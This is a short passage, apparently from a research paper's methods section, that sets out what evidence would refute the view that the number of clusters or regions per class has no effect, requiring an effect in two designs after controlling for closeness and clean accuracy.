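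The view that the number of regions does not matter is the easiest to refute, because an effect of cluster number in either direction would be enough. The effect must appear in both Design 2 and Design 5 and remain after controlling for closeness and clean accuracy. An effect in Design 3 alone would not be enough, because classes with more clusters may also differ in unmeasured ways.
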